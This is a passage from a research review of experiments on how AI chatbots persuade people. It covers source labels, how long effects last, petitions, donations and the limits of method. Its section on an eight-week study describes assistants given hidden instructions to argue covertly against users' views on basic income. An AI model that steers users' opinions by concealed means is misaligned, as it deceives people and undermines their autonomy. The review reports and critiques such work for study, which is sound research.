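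No two results share a model and a subject area but differ in format. All the results for Claude come from conversations, and all those for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from single messages. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its messages were about health and its conversations about politics. The estimate of 0.49 therefore depends on the assumption that the effects of model, subject and format are additive. The paper also gives the number of results from conversations as five in one place and four in another.

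Because AI texts contained more analysis and human texts more emotion, the meta-analysis suggests that AI persuades well by the central route and people by the peripheral route. Like the labels for persuasive techniques, this evidence describes the texts, not how people read them. The researchers note that existing studies almost exclusively measured outcomes, such as attitudes and intentions, rather than the psychological processes behind them.

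## Who readers think is speaking

A resident may respond differently to the same case for a car ban if she thinks it comes from a transport expert, a neighbour or a machine. Psychologists call a source *credible* when people consider it expert and trustworthy. Under the ELM, a source's expertise or likeability should matter most as a cue for people who give the message little thought, as expertise did in the 1981 exam experiment. In both models, the source can also bias how careful readers interpret an ambiguous claim, for example that a ban in another city "changed shopping habits".

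### What kind of source an AI is

To apply these predictions to AI, researchers need to know what kind of source people think it is. Developers present their models as experts. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) note in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that Anthropic has credited Claude with "graduate level expert reasoning". Politicians more often treat AI as a company's product with a slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) note in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that Donald Trump has called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have warned that it repeats biases in its training data. Much AI-written text also circulates without an author's name.

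Researchers often add two ideas to the ELM and the HSM to predict the effect of an AI label. One is the *machine heuristic*, proposed by the communication researcher Shyam Sundar, a rule of thumb that a machine's output is accurate and neutral. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which partisan Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when the stated source was an AI. They doubt that the heuristic extends to chatbots, because it was established in research on news recommendation systems, which do not argue with users.

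The other idea is the *persuasion knowledge model*, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. People learn from experience how sellers and campaigners operate, and they respond differently once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* gives the example of a social media follower who learns that a company paid for an influencer's recommendation, and suggests that this discovery often activates the central route. But the follower might reject the product because of the payment, without considering the product itself, and the payment would then be a cue.

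Both ideas can predict that an AI label will help or that it will hurt, depending on what readers believe about AI.

| Readers believe that AI | Idea | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Is accurate and neutral | Machine heuristic | More persuasion |
| Makes things up | Machine heuristic fails | Less persuasion |
| Has no wish to persuade anyone | Persuasion knowledge | More persuasion |
| Serves a company or a campaign | Persuasion knowledge | Less persuasion |

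A study that does not measure these beliefs can explain any result afterwards by choosing the right row.

### Labels on a single message

Gallegos and colleagues tested the label's effect by keeping the text constant. They had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, and corrected factual errors by hand. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated the policy again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be told that the message came from an "expert AI model", that it came from a human policy expert, or nothing about its author.

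The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The table shows how much the label changed that effect.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI label minus human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label minus no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |

The second row matters more for laws that require AI labels, because texts by people would normally carry no label. The data are compatible with a label reducing the effect by up to 1.7 points, about a sixth of the average, but not with it removing most of a message's influence. Among readers who saw no label, about 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

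Other details make the result less general than the paper's title. Older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points (plausible range 0.46 to 5.80). Both labels contained the word "expert", so the experiment compared two kinds of expert rather than comparing an expert with a non-expert, as the 1981 study did.

The human expert label was only about 1.15 points better than no label, based on the difference between their rows in the table. This is surprising under the ELM, because Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies on which few people would have much at stake, and expertise should work well as a cue in those conditions. One reason may be that they had told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement, so even readers who saw no label learned that experts supported the policy. Messages built on personal stories might depend more on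 who seems to be telling them.

The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, but the effect was smaller when the arguments were strong. The ELM would predict this if strong arguments allowed careful readers to judge the corrections without relying on the source.

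### Ratings of the source

People often rate an AI source lower without being any less willing to follow it. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Böhm and colleagues in which revealing that an AI had written some advice lowered ratings of the author's competence, but not ratings of the advice or people's intention to use or share it. In *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, people who thought a video's narrator was an AI rated the speaker 3.25 on average, compared with 3.65 among those who thought the narrator was human. Their ratings of the video's effectiveness and credibility did not differ significantly. However, the study was small, and people can rate a video as effective without changing their attitudes.

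Ratings can also favour AI. In *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), people read a message that opposed their own view on a divisive issue. The text was always the same, but the stated source varied. The table gives the average ratings from two of the experiments, both on universal healthcare.

| Rating | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Healthcare expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
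| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

The first two columns come from an experiment with 457 people and the last two from one with 449. Readers thought the expert was much more eager to persuade them than ChatGPT was, although the same text was attributed to both. This fits the view in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* that people see artificial agents as lacking their own goals, and so focus on how these agents act rather than why.

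In two further experiments, people said they were more receptive to the opposing message when it came from an AI. But the human sources were a social media influencer and an advocacy group, which most readers would expect to have an agenda, so the result may reflect distrust of such sources as much as trust in AI. People can also be receptive to a message without changing their minds, and Lu and colleagues call their evidence on attitude change preliminary.

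### Labels in conversation

In several studies of live conversation, researchers told people that the chatbot they were talking to was a person. Boissin and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI that argued against it. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief about equally in both groups (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

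For *Artificial Influence*, Goel and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind*, describing ChatGPT as a human expert increased belief change, while identifying it as ChatGPT had no effect.

Ballot and colleagues expected an AI label to make a chatbot more persuasive. They reasoned that people feel less need to defend themselves against a machine, don't worry about losing face in front of it, and consider it neutral. In their study, people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debated it with a chatbot, which the researchers presented either as an AI or as a student of communication, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The study had 554 participants, including a control group.

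Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when the speaker was labeled an AI and by 12.9 points when labeled a human. The difference of 5.88 points (plausible range 2.58 to 9.17), or 0.30 standard deviations, is in the opposite direction to the prediction. Participants rated the supposed AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom and self-image. They did not report counterarguing significantly less with it.

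The size of this difference depends on an exclusion. Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those with the human label, and there was no matching exclusion from the AI group. People who suspect a trick may also be hard to persuade. If the 87 had not changed their beliefs at all, the average fall in the whole human-label group would have been about

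$$\frac{180 \times 12.9 + 87 \times 0}{180 + 87} \approx 8.7 \text{ points},$$

only 1.6 points more than with the AI label. The researchers found no difference between the excluded and the retained participants in initial belief, age or education, but this does not show that the two groups would have responded alike. Gallegos and colleagues included everyone in their main analysis. When they dropped people who did not believe the label, the human label's advantage rose from 1.04 points to 1.82.

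Ballot and colleagues also estimated that perceived neutrality accounted for 3.86 of the 5.88 points. But they measured neutrality after the debate, and people may call a partner neutral because they have come to agree with it. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, a stronger belief in the machine heuristic correlated with more belief change (0.33), but this correlation has the same problem.

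Under the ELM, people should rely less on cues such as the source when the topic is health, because they have more at stake. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people who care about an issue may still use the source as additional information to reach an accurate judgement, which the HSM allows for. Attitudes to chatbots may also have worsened since Boissin and colleagues collected their data, which could help explain why the source would matter.

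### A source with a motive

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how people respond to an AI after being told that it may favour the opposing party. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans each hold a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which argued against an economic misconception the participant held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first saw a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the opposing party. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

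Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by only 0.86, a reduction in persuasion of

$$\frac{1.20 - 0.86}{1.20} \approx 28\%.$$

The lighter warning reduced persuasion by 23%. The lighter and stronger warnings both reduced persuasion significantly more than a third message, which mentioned bias in general and said AI companies try to correct it. Without a warning, 34.4% of people fully reversed their view, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

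In the transcripts, people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they were more dismissive. If they had used the bias as a cue to stop listening, they should have written less or dismissed the arguments. In the ELM, their response looks like biased elaboration. It also fits persuasion knowledge, since people resisted once they had a reason to suspect a motive.

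This evidence about process is weaker than the evidence that persuasion fell. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, rated argumentativeness by comparing transcripts in pairs, and the number of words someone types only roughly measures how much they think. People who stayed unconvinced for some other reason would also have had more to argue about. If the warning worked by provoking party loyalty, it should have affected strong partisans more, but the researchers found no significant difference.

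Suspicion may also depend on how the AI argues. In *LLMs as Scalable Tools for Interactive Consumer Behavior Experiments*, factual appeals about meat or online shopping worked better than overtly manipulative ones, and people who perceived manipulation resisted more. Participants who already trusted AI were easier to persuade.

### A partner who cannot be persuaded

The marketing researchers Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung propose a different reason why the source matters in conversation. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was another participant.

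Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. Tomaino and Jung measured counterarguing in what participants typed and found that this group openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's account gives the direction of these results but not their size.

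The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with a partner they cannot persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Many said that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its programming fixed its position.

Three further tests support this account. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. When the message was one-way, so that participants could not reply, the AI label no longer gave an advantage. These tests are more informative than a correlation between arguing and persuasion because the researchers changed the conditions for arguing and measured the effect on persuasion. But they are not conclusive. Telling people that an AI is open to persuasion may suggest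 that the experimenter wants them to try, and instructing people to persuade shows that arguing matters but not why they normally hold back from arguing.

The central finding fits the ELM and the cognitive-response research behind it, in which people resist a message by thinking of objections. It also fits the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, where people tended to move towards the side they had argued for. It adds a belief about whether the source can be persuaded, which neither model lists among the features of a source. Persuadability is separate from expertise and trustworthiness, since an expert can be open-minded and a layperson stubborn. Psychologists developed the older models mainly with speeches, articles and advertisements, where the audience could not change the speaker's mind.

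The result does not show what people do instead of arguing. Tomaino says they listen, but someone who types no objections may be considering the arguments openly, objecting silently or paying little attention. Varying the strength of the arguments would help distinguish these possibilities. If people think less about everything an AI tells them, the AI label should make weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, as distraction did in the 1976 experiment. If they still consider the arguments but stop defending their own view, the label should make both weak and strong arguments more persuasive.

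The studies that measured attitude or belief change disagree about the AI label, though they also differed in who the supposed human was.

| Study | Format | Supposed human | AI label compared with human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Message | Policy expert | No significant difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conversation | Expert | No significant difference |
| Goel and colleagues | Conversation | Expert | Less persuasive |
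| Ballot and colleagues | Conversation | Student, journalist or trainee | Less persuasive |
| Tomaino and Jung | Conversation | Another participant | More persuasive |

Tomaino and Jung's account would predict Gallegos and colleagues' result, because the readers in that study could not reply. The other results are harder to reconcile with it. An AI label may make people both argue less and trust the source less. On exercise times, a stranger's opinion is worth no more than a chatbot's, so the drop in arguing would matter more. On vaccines or conspiracies, the drop in trust may matter more, particularly if the AI is compared with an expert. People may also expect an expert to be about as hard to persuade as a machine, and so have little reason to argue with either. An experiment could test this by varying the topic and the kind of human independently, and measuring before the conversation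 how much people trust the source and how persuadable they think it is.

### Comparable scores

DiGiuseppe and Robison's one-screen warning cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect by 28%. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o differed by about 25%. Two benchmarks that introduced the same model differently could therefore produce scores as far apart as if they had tested different models. Researchers need to report each score with the exact words used to introduce the persuader, including any claim about its expertise, developer or purpose.

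Comparisons between AI and people also depend on whether and how a study discloses the source. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* distinguishes studies that hide the source, studies that disclose it truthfully, and studies that put either label on the same text. Suppose, hypothetically, that an unlabeled AI message moves readers by 10 points, an unlabeled human message moves them by 8, and an AI label reduces the effect by 2. A study that hid the source would show AI ahead, while one that disclosed it would show a tie. Noels and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Schneiders and colleagues' research on legal advice, where people were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's only when they did not know the source.

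Hiding the source does not stop people from guessing, so researchers should also ask participants who they thought was speaking. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI normally sent almost 300 words in under a second, which may have revealed that it was an AI. Slowing it down and shortening its replies may have made it seem more human. If people argue more with a partner they take for a person, some of the 4.2 points the AI lost could have come from seeming more human. The main analysis should still include everyone assigned a label, because excluding people who did not believe the label can create a difference between the groups.

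Participants also need to have the same opportunity to reply and the same goal across models. An instruction to "debate" a chatbot gives people a reason to argue, while an instruction to "discuss" may not. The date of the study matters too, because a label that was harmless in 2024 may not be harmless after years of political argument about AI.

The same problem arises in the prompts of benchmarks that use judge models instead of human readers. Chen and colleagues found that judge models gave too much weight to signs of credibility, so describing the persuader as an expert could raise a judge's score more than it would sway a person. Developers can check for this by having the judge score the same replies with different descriptions of the persuader, then comparing the changes with those from an experiment that varies the label for human readers.

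## Persistence, action and everyday use

Nearly all the effects described so far come from questions people answered within minutes of reading a message or finishing a chat. The ELM predicts that, over the following weeks, attitudes formed by careful thought will last longer and guide behaviour better. Since 2024, researchers have re-contacted participants months later, offered them real petitions and charities to support, and put a persuasive chatbot into everyday use. This work is better evidence of how much AI persuasion matters in practice than of whether the ELM's prediction is right.

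### How long the changes last

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found one of the most durable effects. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in the control group. The researchers asked again after ten days and two months and found no significant change. Their estimate rules out an average rebound of more than about 2.3 points. Even if the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

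Political opinions returned toward their earlier positions much faster. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted the people who had discussed British policy proposals with an AI or a human persuader. The 2,782 who replied had had their conversations five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten. The table gives the effects in points on the 100-point attitude scale.

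| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | Plausible range at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

Together, the two political studies suggest that the effect does not fade at a constant rate. If 40% of it survived each month, the share left after ten months would be

$$0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001,$$

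or practically nothing of the original 12.9 points. The remaining 1.9 points could mean that the loss is fast at first and then slows down. Alternatively, a minority may have kept most of their change while everyone else went back to their old opinion. A defender of the ELM would expect that minority to be the people who had thought hardest about the arguments, but an average cannot show whether they were. The calculation is also rough, because the studies used different models and issues.

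The conspiracy result may have lasted because it concerned facts. People can remember the ordinary explanation for a suspicious photograph, whereas an opinion on taxation depends on many considerations, and they come across new ones every week. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a pilot study that gives this idea some support. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The two groups initially differed by 0.17 standard deviations on a five-question index, by 0.10 three weeks later and by a non-significant 0.03 after nine weeks. But after eight weeks, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by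 about 0.1 standard deviations. By then the groups no longer differed on whether social media do more good than harm, though the chatbot had barely changed that judgement initially.

### Persistence as evidence of careful thought

The 2024 conspiracy study also found a small effect on theories the chatbot had not discussed. Belief in 15 common conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. Costello and colleagues take this wider effect and the persistence of the main effect as signs that participants seriously considered the arguments, as people do on the central route.

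*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) makes a similar inference from a much shorter interval. In an experiment with 400 people, conversations with an AI raised a measure of intellectual humility by 0.187 points relative to a control group, and the estimate was the same 14 days later. That comparison is uncertain by about 0.09 points either way, so nearly half of the effect could have disappeared undetected. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was, if anything, larger after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants. Two weeks is also a short time to call a change lasting, given how much the political effects shrank over the following months.

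Inferring careful thought from persistence runs the ELM's prediction backwards, because cues can produce lasting attitudes too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a change lasts two months in 80% of cases where people weighed the arguments and in 40% of cases where they relied on cues. If both routes seemed equally likely beforehand, finding that a change had lasted would raise the probability of the central route to

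$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 67\%.$$

This evidence is useful but far from proof. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the process is unusually hard to confirm because every conversation was different and mixed arguments with social cues.

The comparison between AI and human persuaders comes closer to a test. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if AI had a larger effect because people were simply impressed by the number of facts or had little chance to object, that effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Instead, 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. These shares are imprecise, since dividing the ranges in the table by the immediate effects gives 3% to 26% for AI and 0% to 26% for human persuaders. The results therefore do not show that a larger share of AI's influence lasts, but they make it unlikely that AI's influence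 vanished while that of human persuaders survived.

Several things could explain why AI's share did not fade faster. People may have weighed at least some of its claims, and someone who has heard 37 claims needs to remember only one good reason to keep part of a new opinion. The human persuaders may also have relied on cues, such as seeming sincere, in which case both effects would fade at a similar rate. Or AI's effect may have faded faster in the first weeks, with the difference no longer visible once both effects had almost gone. Only the first of these explanations involves the central route. The ELM's prediction also applies to attitudes that have changed by equal amounts, whereas AI's immediate effect was nearly twice that of human persuaders.

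A proper test would vary how much people think, for example by distracting half of them, and then compare people whose attitudes had initially moved equally far. It would also re-contact them several times and present the opposing case once, to test whether the new attitudes resist attack. The political and conspiracy follow-ups only asked people for their opinions again. They do ease the common worry that people merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because such people would have little reason to give the same answer ten months later.

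### Petitions

Most studies of AI persuasion measure only what people say they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also measured whether people acted. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, for example to protect trees or change the voting system, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

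The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). But the prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. One prompt asked the model for facts and evidence about the issue, the kind of prompt that had changed attitudes most in 2025. The researchers cite Petty and Cacioppo as one of its sources.

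| Experiment | Outcome | Issue-information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Support for the petition | +0.20 standard deviations | +0.07 standard deviations |
| September 2025 | Signing | +12 points | +13 points |
| March 2026 | Signing | +16 points | +20 points |

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly firm commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7.

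How much people felt they had learned showed the same pattern. In the first experiment, this rating correlated at 0.87 with a condition's effect on support, but at −0.15 with its effect on signing. The effects on support and signing were almost unrelated to each other, with correlations of 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second.

Those last two correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they do not exclude a moderate relationship. With 15 conditions, the plausible range around 0.05 is roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight it is wider. Errors in the estimates also push correlations towards zero, particularly when the conditions differ as little as they did on signing. The information prompt's poor result in the second experiment is better evidence, because the strategies' effects on signing differed by more than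 chance would explain (*p* = 0.002).

One reason for the mismatch is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. In the car-ban example, a resident who has wanted the ban for years may sign a petition after a short chat without changing her opinion, which political scientists call mobilisation, as distinct from persuasion. An opponent whose agreement rises from 20 to 35 has changed his mind considerably but still has no reason to sign.

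This does not refute the ELM's claim about behaviour. Many of the people who signed had formed their attitudes long before the experiment, perhaps after much thought, and the study did not record how. A test would have to offer the same opportunity to act to people who had come to agree equally strongly by different routes. The results do count against the idea, which the ELM seems to suggest, that more information leads to more thought, then firmer attitudes and finally more action.

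### Donations

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. AI's advantage of 14.7 pence (plausible range 11.3 to 18.1) came partly from more people giving and partly from larger gifts. Participants rated the AI higher on all seven strategies the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and planning. Because the ratings rose together, they cannot be used to identify which strategy worked. People who had just decided to give may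 have remembered the whole conversation more favourably.

The AI's success with facts about donations can be reconciled with the petition study by distinguishing reasons to care about an issue, such as how many children live in poverty, from reasons to give, such as what a pound can buy. The petition study tested these two kinds of information as separate strategies, and information about the issue produced the fewest signatures. A supporter of the ELM could say that people act when they have weighed arguments about the action itself. This hypothesis is reasonable, but neither study was designed to test it.

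About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect any longer. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 pence, with a range from −2.2 to 5.0, so up to about a third of the AI's original advantage could have remained. Under the ELM, a disappearing effect would suggest that the conversation had worked through cues. But people may also feel they have already done their part, or may need someone to ask them again. A fundraiser could still count the first conversation as a success, since the charity keeps the money whether or not the donor's attitude lasts.

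### Attitude change as a proxy

In these experiments, conversations that moved opinions on average also produced signatures and donations, so attitude change is a fair guide to whether AI can influence people. However, it is a poor guide to which model or prompt would influence behaviour most, which is the comparison most benchmarks are designed to make. A developer who tested only attitudes might approve a chatbot that seldom changes minds but is very good at getting existing supporters to act.

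The behaviour in these studies also required little of participants. Signing took a minute and the bonus was small, so the results may not extend to voting or vaccination. Costello and colleagues measured only intentions. After the conversations, people were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their conspiracy theory, but their intention to join a protest in support of it did not fall significantly. Few had intended to join one beforehand, so there was little room for a decrease.

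### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure a persuasive conversation took place. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built an assistant that could search the web, write code and answer spoken questions, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

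For the next eight weeks, the *stealth* group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). It could argue at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the discussion already touched on a subject such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the normal assistant. At the end, one of these groups also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

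| | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | Plausible range | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 21 percentage points |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect, partly because the stealth assistant often had no chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of its users. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the stealth group still never came across the subject.

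Failing to reach people is a different problem from failing to persuade them, and the experiment makes it possible to separate the two. Some users saw basic income mentioned without the assistant taking its assigned side. Among those who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the share who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was

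$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the overall effect, but only to about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. Most of the gap comes from how little the assistant persuaded the people it did reach.

The arguments in the stealth conversations were short and reached people who were thinking about something else. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. A user who asks for help with a household budget has a reason to examine the budget advice but hardly any reason to examine a passing remark about national policy. The ELM would predict little central processing here, but the study did not measure what users thought. More exposure did not seem to make the arguments more persuasive. The third of users whose earlier conversations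 offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not move further.

Fading probably also contributed to the small stealth effect. Among people who happened to have a conversation that offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect of meeting an argument was 0.14 standard deviations. With a seven-day window, it was 0.09. These groups were not random, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it points to a weakness in the headline result, which compares arguments spread over eight weeks with a conversation that had only just ended. If the overt effect faded as GPT-4o's did in 2025, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, and the ratio would fall from ten to about four. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that would have measured this, but cancelled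 it because the stealth effect was so small.

Hidden instructions alone do not seem to be the main problem. In the social media pilot, the chatbot also concealed its aim, yet moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations when people had been paid to discuss the subject. Concealment did have drawbacks over the longer period. Users of the stealth assistant rated it as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the control group.

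### Paid participants and ordinary users

Participants in a paid study have quiet time, a clear topic and a reason to read what the chatbot writes, which is much of what the ELM says careful thought requires. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On these figures AI is cheaper, but by much less than if only the cost of generating text were counted.

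Some evidence suggests that paid participants take the conversations seriously. In the 2025 experiments, people could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. Costello and colleagues repeated their experiment with a survey company whose respondents tend to be inattentive, and belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 11 points. Neither result shows that people would start such conversations unpaid. Velez and colleagues found that only about 0.7% of the conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though the elections were a few weeks away.

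Results from paid surveys are best read as the effect of a conversation *if it happens*. To estimate the effect on a whole population, we also need to know how many people have such conversations and how much of the change lasts. Suppose that 10% of voters had one conversation like those in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders. The average opinion among all voters would move by

$$0.10 \times 12.9 \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

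straight afterwards, and by about 0.2 points at the time of the follow-up. Repeated conversations might add to this or keep the effect alive, which the follow-ups did not test. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may also be harder to move than those who do so for money, because they are likely to have firmer opinions.

The stealth experiment is also an imperfect guide to everyday use. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and participants were paid for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. They also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. A company that trained a model to persuade, or gave it less cautious instructions, might have a larger effect, though its users would be more likely to notice. The study covered only one policy, chosen because opinions on it should be easy to change, so the effect could well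 be smaller on a more divisive issue.

### The case against stimulus and response

Some communication researchers think there is a more basic problem than payment. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that before-and-after experiments treat the chatbot as a fixed stimulus and persuasion as a response inside one person's head. In their view, a message's effect depends on what the user takes the chatbot to be. One user may think it consults all available knowledge, while another may think it repeats its owner's politics. In transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy study, they found a participant who wrote, "I can't argue with a computer," and people who dismissed the chatbot as naive for trusting official sources.

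Wardle and colleagues also question what such an experiment tests. A single paragraph of instructions produced 1.4 million words of conversation, and each conversation depended on what the participant wrote, so the experimenters controlled the instructions but not the arguments. Wardle and colleagues recommend asking participants beforehand how they see the chatbot, interviewing them afterwards, following them for longer, and studying the wording of the prompt. They accept that randomised experiments remain essential for establishing cause and effect.

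An experiment with uncontrolled conversations can still measure an average effect, but it is limited in what it can explain. Similarly, a randomized trial of a teaching method can show whether pupils taught by that method learn more, even though no two lessons are alike. It cannot show which part of the lesson made the difference, and a trial of a prompt has the same limit.

Experiments can also be long and realistic. Velez and colleagues followed people for eight weeks while they used an assistant for their own purposes. Random assignment let the researchers detect an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations. No one could have found it by reading transcripts or interviewing users, most of whom would not have known that their opinions had shifted.

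Transcripts are more useful for deciding what to test. Wardle and colleagues worry that arguing with a chatbot may strengthen the beliefs of people who resist it, and the angry replies they found make this concern reasonable. Only a comparison with a control group can show whether this happens. In the 2024 study, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group even among people who considered their conspiracy theory extremely important. Belief therefore did not usually strengthen in that group, although the average could include a minority whose belief did.
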